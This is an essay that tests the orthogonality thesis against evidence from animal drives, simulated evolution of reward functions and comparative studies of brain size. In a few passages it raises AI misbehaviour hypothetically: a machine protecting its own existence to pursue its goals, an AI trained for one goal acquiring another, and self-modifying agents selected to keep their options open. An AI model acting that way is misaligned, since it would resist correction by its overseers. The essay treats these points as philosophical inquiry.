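# Intelligence and drives in evolved minds: what nature suggests about the orthogonality thesis

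## What evolved minds could show about intelligence and goals

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Before computers, every known intelligent mind had evolved by natural selection and had drives such as hunger and fear, often along with attachment and rivalry. Intelligence and these drives might occur together because of something about intelligence, because of how selection works, or just because related animals inherit similar brains.

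Chimpanzees and octopuses both solve puzzles. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes*, Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011) tested whether chimpanzees could get a peanut that was out of reach in a tube. In one population none succeeded, but in another a fifth added water until the nut floated up, and only when they needed to. In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) report that all seven of their octopuses learned to lever an L-shaped food container through a tight hole.

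Male chimpanzees depend on allies, while many cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) live short and largely solitary lives (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*). *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) analysed 56 births with known fathers at Gombe in Tanzania. A male whose number of close associates was one standard deviation above average had 63% higher odds of fathering a given infant than an average male of the same age and rank. Low-ranking males who bonded with the top male also fathered more infants. A male chimpanzee with no interest in allies would therefore probably leave fewer offspring, but the same lack of interest would not harm an octopus, which has no allies.

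### What the thesis claims

The standard wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2012). *The Superintelligent Will* describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and says that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

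The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents could exist. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that "there exists at least one possible agent" with the goal in question, and adds that the claim need not hold for every design. One example in the entry is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. This limit is not evidence against the thesis, because another design might not share it. Likewise, even if no chimpanzee brain could work properly without a wish for company, that would not be evidence against the thesis, because other kinds of mind might not need one.

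A correlation in nature cannot refute the thesis by itself. Every fast car in a town might be red without redness having anything to do with speed. The thesis does not claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, although statisticians use "orthogonal" in that sense. Bostrom expects intelligence and familiar drives to go together in evolved creatures, and would not be surprised by an intelligent alien that cared about food, injury and its offspring.

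The thesis has limits that its defenders accept. Bostrom notes that a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis, narrows the dispute further to whether highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Less intelligent agents are not in dispute, because anyone can make an agent stupider.

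Animals might provide evidence on two questions about the orthogonality thesis. The first is whether its strong form is true. This form says that an agent with a strange goal needs no special complication or defect, and faces no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. Arbital distinguishes it from the existence claim, which says only that such an agent is possible. If some animal drive did cognitive work that nothing else could do as well, that would count against the strong form. The second question is which minds are likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts "logical orthogonality", the existence claim, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. Animals offer much more evidence on this second question, because a real process produced their minds.

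### Intelligence, drives and fitness

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A slightly broader definition works better for animals: the ability to learn, predict and solve problems across varied situations in pursuit of goals. The words "varied situations" matter because the orthogonality debate is mostly about what Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call "improvisational intelligence", the ability to cope with new problems. They distinguish it from "dedicated intelligence", the ability to solve a fixed set of problems well. A desert ant that wanders far in search of food and then walks home in a straight line has a high degree of dedicated intelligence.

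Cosmides and Tooby report the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that intelligence can be defined only relative to a creature's goals. Otherwise, a toadstool would count as brilliant at staying exactly where it is. The argument implies that an intelligent agent must have some goal, but not which one.

A drive is an inborn tendency to seek or avoid certain states, as in hunger, fear, curiosity or attachment. Drives typically supply final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as a lonely animal seeks company. An agent adopts instrumental goals because they help it achieve something else. Bostrom remarks that most people file their taxes although nobody has a drive to do so. It can be hard to tell from behaviour which kind of goal an agent has. Almost any agent with a long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence, so a machine that protected itself might have a survival drive,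 or might only need to keep existing to achieve some other goal.

Fitness is the expected contribution of a trait or gene to later generations, and selection sorts traits and genes by it. Feldblum and colleagues used the number of infants fathered as a proxy for fitness, which is common. Animals do not need to want fitness or have any idea of it, and the taste for sugar shows how much what they want can differ from fitness.

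Selection has probably kept the sweet receptor working in plant-eating animals because sweetness marks plants that are rich in calories, according to *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth*. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that most newborn mammals like sweet tastes. But the animal wants the sweetness itself. In the experiments of *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, virtually all rats chose saccharin, which has no calories, over intravenous cocaine, and kept choosing it as the experimenters raised the amount of work required to get it. People who buy diet drinks enjoy them even though they know what is in them, so a mistaken expectation of calories can't explain their enjoyment, as it might explain the rats' choice.

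Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls mechanisms of this sort "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. They act inside the animal as stand-ins for natural selection, steering it away from a bad option before that option kills it. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry even if it knows nothing about poison. These selectors also decay when they stop being useful. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced cats' indifference to sugar to a broken receptor gene.

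### Three explanations of a coupling

Suppose a survey of intelligent species found that all of them had a particular drive, such as attachment to companions. This would be a coupling, meaning a regular association between intelligence and a drive, whatever its cause. There are three main ways to explain it.

Intelligence might require drives. Heylighen argues more generally that knowledge and values evolved together and cannot be separated in a mind that copes with the real world. Such a mind faces too many options to consider them all. Even in chess, a player has about 30 possible moves per turn over about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games. No computer could go through them all, and life offers far more options than chess. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant before it starts to reason, and Heylighen holds that values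 provide it.

This is a persuasive argument for having some values, but a much weaker one for any particular drive, because a wish for paperclips also makes some things relevant and others not. Arbital makes a similar point about curiosity. A paperclip maximiser (the stock example of a powerful mind with a pointless goal) would not need to enjoy science to do it, if it could see that scientific knowledge leads to more paperclips. A real mind with limited computing power might not always see this in time, and this is where the requirement explanation is most plausible.

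Alternatively, selection might tend to produce intelligence and certain drives together, with neither depending on the other. Heylighen explains dominance this way. Organisms that compete for scarce resources evolve a tendency to acquire them and keep rivals away from them, and in social species this leads to pecking orders. On this account, a clever ape cares about rank because its ancestors competed for resources, not because it is clever.

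Or the drive might be older than the intelligence. If a common ancestor had it, and several of its descendants later became intelligent, they would all have the drive today, even if it contributed nothing to their intelligence.

The explanations have different implications for a mind that did not evolve. If intelligence requires the drive, then any sufficiently intelligent machine will have it, or some working equivalent, however its makers built it. The orthogonality thesis would then be false for every goal that excluded the drive.

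If selection produces intelligence and a drive together, a machine should have the drive only if something in its own history resembles the pressure that produced them. Heylighen sees no reason for AI to want domination, since users select it for being useful. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, however, argues that agents that compete and modify themselves would undergo Darwinian selection, which would favour those that value intelligence and keep their options open. These views differ on which pressures future machines will face, and evidence from animals cannot settle that.

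If the drive comes from a common ancestor, its presence in animals is no reason to expect anything similar in a machine built from scratch. A machine could still inherit the drive by another route. Bostrom's example is a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the motives of the person it came from.

Evidence from nature can distinguish between some of these explanations. One highly intelligent species without the drive would refute the requirement explanation for that drive, at least up to that species' level of intelligence. Several lineages that acquired the drive separately would count heavily against common inheritance. But even if intelligence and the drive occurred together in every lineage on Earth, that would not distinguish requirement from selection, because all of those lineages went through selection. This is one reason to ask whether evolved minds are a biased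 sample of possible minds. Curiosity, rivalry and attachment could also each have a different explanation.

### Convergent evolution and shared ancestry

It therefore matters whether two species evolved a trait separately or inherited it from a common ancestor. The wings of bats and birds illustrate both. The last common ancestor of bats and birds had forelimbs but could not fly, and each lineage later evolved wings from those forelimbs. The wings are an example of convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Bats and birds still share the forelimb itself, with the same arm bones, through common ancestry, which biologists call homology.

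Drives can have the same mixed history. Birds lost one half of the two-part sweet receptor that mammals use. Hummingbirds live largely on nectar, and *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* describes how they came to detect sugar again with a repurposed amino acid receptor, which contains the other half of the mammalian sweet receptor. Their ability to taste sugar is therefore new, but it evolved partly from inherited material. Similarly, whether attachment in crows and apes is "the same" depends on the level at which they are compared.

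The distinction also affects how much evidence there is. If humans and chimpanzees both inherited a drive from a common ancestor, they are closer to one observation than to two. Distantly related species provide more independent evidence, which is why the octopus gets so much attention in this debate.

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) question whether intelligence converges in the way wings do. They argue that comparative psychologists take their list of abilities from human psychology and then look for those abilities in other animals. For example, they note that researchers ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether humans are wingless crows. On their view, an animal's thinking depends on its particular body and senses, and "general intelligence" may not be one trait that lineages have more or less of. If they are right,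 some apparent links between intelligence and a drive are partly artifacts of the tests.

### Brain size as a stand-in

Many comparisons across species use brain size instead of testing intelligence, because brain size is easier to measure and no single test suits a crow, a dolphin and an octopus. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison of 39 species of mammalian carnivore in which relative brain size did predict success at problem-solving, but the review calls the general hypothesis that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

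Brain size is an imperfect guide to intelligence partly because brains are built differently. Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Counting neurons does not fully solve the problem, because brain size and neuron number are both less closely linked to cognitive ability when a wider range of species is compared, as *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes. Barton and Barrett add that much of the enlarged cortex in primates is associated with vision, so a bigger brain may partly reflect better eyesight.

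A finding that social species have bigger brains is evidence of a link between intelligence and drives only if brain size indicates intelligence and living in a group indicates wanting company.

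## Theory and simulated evolution: how selection builds drives and learning together

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect drives in any animal that learns, whatever the size of its brain. Learning requires a goal, and fitness is a poor one because animals cannot sense it, whereas they can sense sweetness, pain or the presence of a companion.

### Why selection does not produce a wish for fitness

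Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, argue that no general sign of success correlates with fitness in every part of life. For example, an animal can't use the signs of a good meal to choose a mate. An animal that simply aimed to do well would therefore have no single measure of doing well.

Some effects on fitness are also impossible to detect within one lifetime. Plants contain toxins that an adult liver handles easily but that sometimes harm an embryo. A woman could never learn from her own experience which foods to avoid, because she eats thousands of compounds a day, pregnancies fail for many reasons, and early losses often go unnoticed. But if women who felt sick at risky foods in early pregnancy had slightly more surviving children, the tendency would spread by selection over thousands of generations. Ermer and colleagues explain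 morning sickness this way. They propose that the mother's body becomes quicker to reject food while the embryo is most at risk, and less quick later, when calories matter more. Epidemiologists can now find such links by comparing thousands of pregnancies, so the limit applies to minds that can learn only from their own experience.

Other effects are visible but come too late for an animal to learn much from them. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) considers a simulated animal that gets a large reward for each surviving offspring. The animal would have to take many unrewarded actions, perhaps several times each, before it got a reward to learn from, and it would be unlikely to take them all by chance.

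Selection therefore favours drives tied to things that an animal can detect, and the animal learns how to satisfy them where it lives. Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness, so they run the mechanisms that helped their ancestors even when the benefit is gone, as with the sweetness of saccharin. Ermer and colleagues argue that the mind must contain a great many specialised mechanisms, but the case for inborn drives doesn't depend on that, because a mind with one general way of learning would still need something to mark which outcomes are worth repeating.

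Curiosity seems to be a drive in its own right, although it probably evolved because exploring helped animals find food and escape danger. Psychologists once tried to derive it from hunger and other bodily needs. In Clark Hull's influential theory of motivation, an animal would come to like exploring only because exploring had led to food or safety. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence against this account in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. A learned reward loses its appeal unless the thing it predicts keeps following it, but exploring stays appealing even when food or safety doesn't follow.

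### Whether humans still pursue fitness

Writers on AI often compare training an AI to human evolution. Evolution optimised humans for fitness, they say, but humans use contraception, so an AI trained for one goal may end up with another. The analogy has started a dispute about what, if anything, selection optimises for, and how far humans have departed from it.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay that rejects the analogy, describes a hypothetical breeder who prefers light-coloured moths and lets more of them breed. Each copy of the gene for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and these fitness figures only measure how strong that selection is. The essay applies the same reasoning to nature, where selection favoured light peppered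 moths in England, then dark ones once factories had blackened some cities, then light ones again after the air became cleaner.

A commenter on the essay replies that nature does not pick the favoured trait at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better, so the favoured colour changed while the basis of selection stayed the same. This seems right to me as a description of selection, but it does not imply that any moth wants fitness.

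The essay also denies that contraception marks a break with the past. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden for many years, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things they want. In a 2022 survey that the essay cites, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them.

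The commenter accepts that people have kept their old drives, but argues that these drives now lead to fewer children. The essay's author agrees that a drive can persist after its effect on fitness has changed, but denies that this has made human behaviour unrecognisable. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead counts copies of human genes, and by that measure humans are enormously successful. But an organism can leave many copies of its genes without wanting to, as bacteria do.

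Both sides can therefore agree that fitness is not a final goal for most people, including people who understand evolution. Sperm banks, for example, have to advertise for donors, and few people would give up their enjoyment of landscapes for a mechanism that was better at finding safe places to raise a family. Humans became intelligent enough to discover natural selection, but understanding it did not make them want what it selects for. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence leads every mind to the same goal, though it comes from only one species.

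### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the theory a precise form. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers usually choose the reward. Singh and colleagues asked which reward a process like natural selection would favour, and defined it, in slightly simplified notation, as

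r* = arg max<sub>r ∈ R</sub> 𝔼<sub>E ∼ P</sub> 𝔼<sub>h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩</sub> [F(h)]

Here A is the learner and R is the set of reward functions it could start life with. The learner starts with one of these, r, in an environment E drawn at random from a range of environments P. It lives and learns there, producing a life history h with fitness F(h). The two 𝔼 symbols mean averages, one over environments and one over the different lives that chance could produce in each. The optimal reward function r* is the one that gives the highest average fitness.

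The definition nests one search inside another. Selection searches across lifetimes for a good reward, and within each lifetime learning searches for good behaviour. Fitness is one of the candidate rewards in R, so the optimal reward does at least as well as fitness, and it can do much better, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an animal lives for 20 days and eats either red or blue berries each day. In half of all valleys only the red berries are nourishing, and in the other half only the blue ones are. Nourishing berries always taste sweet. At the end of its life, the animal leaves one offspring for every four nourishing meals it has eaten. It learns by trying each colour once and then sticking to whichever has brought more reward. If the two are tied, it picks one at random each day, with equal odds.

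| Inborn reward | Nourishing meals where red is good | Nourishing meals where blue is good | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having offspring | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Eating red berries | 19 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tasting sweetness | 19 | 19 | 4.75 |

An animal that cares only about offspring gets no reward until the last evening, when it is too late to learn, so it chooses at random for 18 days. An animal that likes red berries learns quickly, but in half the valleys it learns the wrong thing. An animal that likes sweetness wastes one day and then eats well in either kind of valley. Sweetness signals nourishment everywhere, so selection can build in a taste for it, while the colour of the good berries varies and is better learned.

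The best reward depends on the learner as well as its environment. If the animal knew from birth which berries led to offspring, it could eat 20 nourishing meals and leave five offspring without having a sweet tooth. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that for an agent that fully understood cause and effect, a desire for as many descendants as possible would work better than any desire for food or sex. Drives for intermediate goals like these are useful because real animals lack that understanding.

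### Thirst, play and curiosity in small worlds

Singh and colleagues searched for good reward functions by testing many of them, without simulating evolution. In one experiment, they placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty. The best penalty for thirst was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough.

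Another experiment produced something like play. Food was inside closed boxes and escaped soon after the agent opened them. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. The agent spent its early life finding and opening them, so it was ready when the food arrived.

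In a later experiment, Singh and colleagues put the agent in a small maze with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could not see it without going there. Over 10,000 steps, an agent with a reward only for eating ate about one worm on average. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. An agent with the best reward, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things it had not done recently, ate about 409.

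The agent rewarded only for eating worms failed because its learning method assumed that its present surroundings were enough to predict what would happen next. It therefore kept expecting food where it had found food before. A reward for novelty made up for this flaw. Singh and colleagues conclude that compensating for an agent's limits is a major function of such rewards. They also see curiosity and hunger as different only in degree, since both are stand-ins for fitness and hunger is the closer one.

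### Simulations in which goals evolve

Ackley and Littman (1991) had already let goals evolve in a simulated world of plants, predators, trees and walls. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves and changed with experience. The evaluation network, which the agent inherited and could not change, used what the agent sensed to rate its situation with a single number. The agent became more likely to repeat moves that raised this number and less likely to repeat moves that lowered it. The evaluation network therefore worked as an inborn drive. Agents whose inherited network happened to rate nearby plants highly would learn to approach food without a programmer specifying that food was good.

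Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they reported no statistical tests and too few details to repeat the work exactly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, with a limit of 2,000 steps. On average, populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps, those with learning alone 1,015, those that moved at random 864, and those with evolution alone 837.

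This confirms the top of the original ranking, but inheritance added only about 6% to what learning achieved alone. Such short trials may have left little time for good goals to evolve. The design of the learner also mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, populations survived for 1,149 steps with learning alone, longer than the neural agents did with both learning and evolution.

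Learning can work against selection if the drive is wrong. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), simulated agents chose whether to mate. When their reward was based only on energy, they learned to lose interest in mating. Adding a reward for the act of mating solved the problem. This suggests that learning and drives would have to evolve together, because an animal that can change its behaviour to get more of what it likes can also learn not to reproduce.

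### When social drives evolve

Thirst and curiosity benefit the agent that has them. Concern for others is harder to explain, because selfish individuals can take advantage of it. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) studied this with groups of five learning agents in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them unpicked. Each agent received a reward for its own apples plus an inner reward. A small network with evolved weights calculated the inner reward from how well all five agents had been doing.

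Agents with no inner reward scored about zero in Cleanup and picked the orchard bare in Harvest. When players met at random, giving each agent its own evolving reward network made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because the networks tended to evolve selfishly.

Two other arrangements led to cooperation. In one, Wang and colleagues grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly met cooperators. Grouping alone had no effect, but together with individual reward networks it produced very high scores. In the other, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which spread according to the whole group's score. This worked about as well, even though players met at random.

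The social drives that evolved also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' success rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated attitude, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too much. These results show that social drives can evolve in learners of this kind, but the conditions were favorable. The agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which no animal has, and the researchers imposed the shared reward network.

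In Bailey's simulation, drives can change faster than selection alone would allow. Animals inherit a set of numbers from their mothers for how rewarding various things are, along with expectations of how much reward each will bring. They pass on versions adjusted by their own experience. Populations gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful, and responded appropriately to new objects. Because parents hand down what they have learned, the process resembles cultural inheritance more than genetic inheritance. But it shows that a population can replace its goals while its members go on learning in the same way.

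### One learner, many drives

Every successful learner in these models has a drive, but this is limited evidence that intelligence requires drives, because the researchers chose reinforcement learners, which cannot learn without a reward. The models can only show which rewards selection favours, and these change with the environment. The same learning method served thirst in one of Singh and colleagues' worlds and box-opening in another. Wang and colleagues' agents became selfish or cooperative depending on which agents met and whose score counted. In the berry example, if nourishing berries were bitter instead of sweet, selection would favour a taste for bitterness in an animal that learned in the same way.

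This fits the orthogonality thesis, but the dispute is not about agents this simple. The maze experiment seems harder to reconcile with the strong form of the thesis, which holds that a strange goal is no handicap in itself. The agent that wanted only worms was far worse at getting them than the one that mostly wanted novelty. A defender of the thesis can reply, as Arbital does about curiosity, that better reasoning could replace the desire for novelty, since an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would explore without enjoying it. That is a good reply for highly intelligent agents, but animals always have an incomplete understanding, so for them the experiment is a reason to expect curiosity alongside learning.

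If this is right, curiosity compensates for limited intelligence rather than being a product of intelligence, so a better reasoner should need it less. The social drives in Wang and colleagues' games depend instead on how selection acts on individuals and groups. None of these simulations shows whether such drives in turn favour greater intelligence, because the basic method of learning stays fixed while the rewards evolve.

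## Comparisons across species: social life, diet and brain size

Simulations can show which drives help a learner, but they can't explain why chimpanzees became so much more intelligent than mouse lemurs. Biologists have tried to explain such differences by comparing how species live. Some propose that the main pressure for greater intelligence came from the demands of group life (the social intelligence hypothesis), others that it came from finding food and coping with the environment (the ecological intelligence hypothesis). If the social hypothesis is right, intelligent animals should usually have social drives, whereas intelligent solitary animals would be unsurprising under the ecological one.

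### Which drives each hypothesis suggests

The primatologist Alison Jolly (1966) and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) were among the first to link intelligence to social life. Byrne and Whiten later proposed the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, and Dunbar the "social brain" hypothesis, according to *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness in a wild corvid* notes that some versions of the idea emphasise manipulation, and others social learning or cooperation. These versions therefore suggest different drives.

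According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, an animal needs intelligence to outmanoeuvre its rivals. We would expect such an animal to want rank, and allies while they are useful, but not necessarily to be fond of them. If learning from companions matters most, we would expect the animal to be interested in what others are doing.

In Dunbar's version, the problem is keeping a large group together. Dunbar and Shultz (2023), in *Four errors and a fallacy*, point out that some animals fill their stomachs sooner than others, so some want to rest while others want to keep eating. If they all do as they like, the group drifts apart. This version suggests attachment to companions and enough self-control to stay with them.

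The ecological hypotheses link large brains to the demands of getting food. DeCasien argues in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that eating fruit may take more thought than eating leaves, because fruit grows in scattered patches, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin. Other versions emphasize extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as the inside of a nut) or "cognitive buffering", in which intelligence helps an animal survive when its usual food runs short. These hypotheses suggest that intelligent animals would be curious, patient and persistent, but none of them requires an interest in the company of others.

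Diet could also matter simply because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a species may be unable to sustain a large brain without energy-rich food. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, list this "expensive brain" hypothesis separately from the idea that large brains evolved because food is hard to find. If the hypothesis is right, fruit may make a large brain possible without being the reason it evolved.

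### How a comparison across species works

The simplest comparison plots brain size against group size, with one point for each species. Larger animals tend to have larger brains however they live, so researchers also include body mass. A typical model is

log B = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log M + β<sub>2</sub> log G + β<sub>3</sub> log H + ε

Here B is a species' brain size, M its body mass, G its usual group size and H the area of its home range. The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> measures how much brain size rises with group size among species with the same body mass and home range. The error ε is the part of brain size that the model does not explain.

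Ordinary regression assumes species' errors are independent, but related species often deviate in the same way. Suppose one lineage of ten monkey species lives in large groups and has large brains, while another lineage of ten lives in pairs and has small brains. A plot of all 20 species would show a strong link between group size and brain size. But if each species simply inherited both traits from the founder of its lineage, the two traits diverged together only once, which could easily be a coincidence.

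Phylogenetic regression corrects for this with a family tree. It assumes that the errors of two species are correlated in proportion to how much of their history they shared before they split. Researchers estimate a number λ, usually between 0 and 1, that scales these correlations. At 0 the tree has no effect, and at 1 the correlations are as strong as the tree implies. In an estimate of average brain size, two close relatives with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.05 independent species, which is 2/(1 + 0.9).

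The evidence for β<sub>2</sub> then comes from how lineages diverged. If lineages that moved into larger groups repeatedly ended up with larger brains than their closest relatives, the link between group size and brain size is unlikely to be due only to shared ancestry. The regression still can't show which change caused the other.

### Group size against diet in primates

In Dunbar's original comparison (1992), primates that lived in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, relative to the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in their diet was unrelated to this ratio. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared overall brain size across a much larger sample of species. After they controlled for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not.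 Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters.

DeCasien began with a conflict between two earlier studies. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species whose groups contain several breeding males and females. Researchers presented both results as support for the social brain hypothesis, but if the hypothesis can accommodate either result, neither tests it well.

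Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, used two datasets on how primates live to check whether such results hold up when the data change. Body mass alone accounted for 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other. Adding group size, home range, diet, activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees raised these figures only to 80% and 75%. Home range appeared in all seven of the best models, and group size in two.

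When Powell and colleagues limited both datasets to the same species, the significant predictor of brain size was diet in one and home range in the other. The brain measurements were identical, so the disagreement came from the records of behaviour. These records are rough, partly because researchers comparing species have to reduce a varied behaviour to a single number. In one population of yellow baboons, for example, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals.

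Powell and colleagues found a clear link between brain size and group size only when they limited the analysis to species in a small 1981 collection of brain measurements that had supplied much of the earlier support for the social brain hypothesis. They do not conclude that large home ranges made primates intelligent, because range, diet and activity are hard to separate.

Dunbar and Shultz dispute these conclusions. DeCasien and colleagues found no sign that group size mattered (P = 0.74), but when Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed the same data, group size was a highly significant predictor (P = 0.001), and so was diet. A discrepancy this large suggests that the answer depends heavily on choices in the analysis.

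They also object to treating group size and diet as rival explanations. In their view, the need to live in larger groups favoured larger brains, and fruit supplied the energy. Powell and colleagues had considered this idea and argued that it predicts brain size should be linked more closely to diet than to home range, but they did not find this. However, fruit eaters tend to have larger home ranges, so home range may partly be a proxy for diet.

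Dunbar and Shultz add that when they used the other variables to predict group size, only brain size mattered. They take this to mean that brain size limits how large a group a species can manage. But the result would probably look much the same if larger brains had evolved for foraging and later made larger groups possible.

The results also depend on how brain size is measured. Shultz and Dunbar combined 44 published analyses and found that social life tended to go with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet tended to go with brain size relative to body size. They combined P-values, which indicate how consistent a link is, not how strong.

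Other work suggests that both diet and social life may matter. In *Why big brains?* (2021), diet appeared in all the best models of primate brain size, and two measures of social life also had some support. In carnivores the evidence favoured ecology, as it did in Basava and colleagues' comparison of cephalopods. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) proposes that primate brains grew as species came to rely on large groups instead of large bodies for protection from predators, but that large increases in brain size were possible only with more fruit in the diet.

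Primate brain size seems more firmly linked to diet than to group size. It is still unclear whether diet caused large brains to evolve or only supplied the energy for them.

### Pooling studies of many animals

The broadest synthesis, *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), combined 584 effect sizes from 103 studies of animals in 17 orders. Effect sizes express the strength of each relationship on a common scale. The synthesis found support for the social hypothesis in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development. The effects were similar whether researchers measured brains or tested cognition, and whether they worked in captivity or in the wild.

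DeCasien and colleagues asked which features of a species' life best predict brain size in primates, while Speechley and colleagues asked whether social life is associated with cognition across animals. That association could exist even if diet mattered more, so the two studies conflict less directly than they might seem to.

A synthesis can also overestimate an effect, because studies that find one are easier to publish. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues (2025) re-examined 28 papers containing meta-analyses of animal cognition, including the one by Speechley and colleagues. Of the 48 average effects in these papers, 31 were statistically significant, but 18 of these lost significance after a correction for publication bias.

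The individual studies also had, on average, only about a 9% chance of detecting an effect of the corrected size. Significant results from studies this weak usually exaggerate the effect, on average nearly eightfold.

Many of the 28 papers were about other subjects, such as stress and memory in rodents, so these figures don't show whether the social hypothesis is right. Mizuno and colleagues also estimate that a significant pooled average would have the wrong sign only about 1% of the time, even after correction. It therefore seems reasonable to trust the direction of Speechley and colleagues' result more than its strength.

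### Comparisons within a species and within the brain

Comparing members of one species avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, studied two wild populations of a small fish from Lake Tanganyika that shelters in empty snail shells. Where shells were plentiful, a fish had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres, compared with about one where shells were scarce. Fish in the crowded population interacted with others nearly seven times as often but fed at a similar rate. At the same body size, their brains were about 17% larger.

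Because there were only two populations, 14 kilometres apart, some other difference between the sites, such as the number of predators, could be responsible. Ma and colleagues also note that fish with larger brains may cope better with company.

Tests of cognition give some support to the social hypothesis. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) reports that Australian magpies in larger groups perform better on cognitive tests, as do members of some other species. But the benefit may be limited to social skills. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* compared six species and found that those living in larger groups did better only on tests of social cognition. If so, group life does not explain intelligence in the broader sense.

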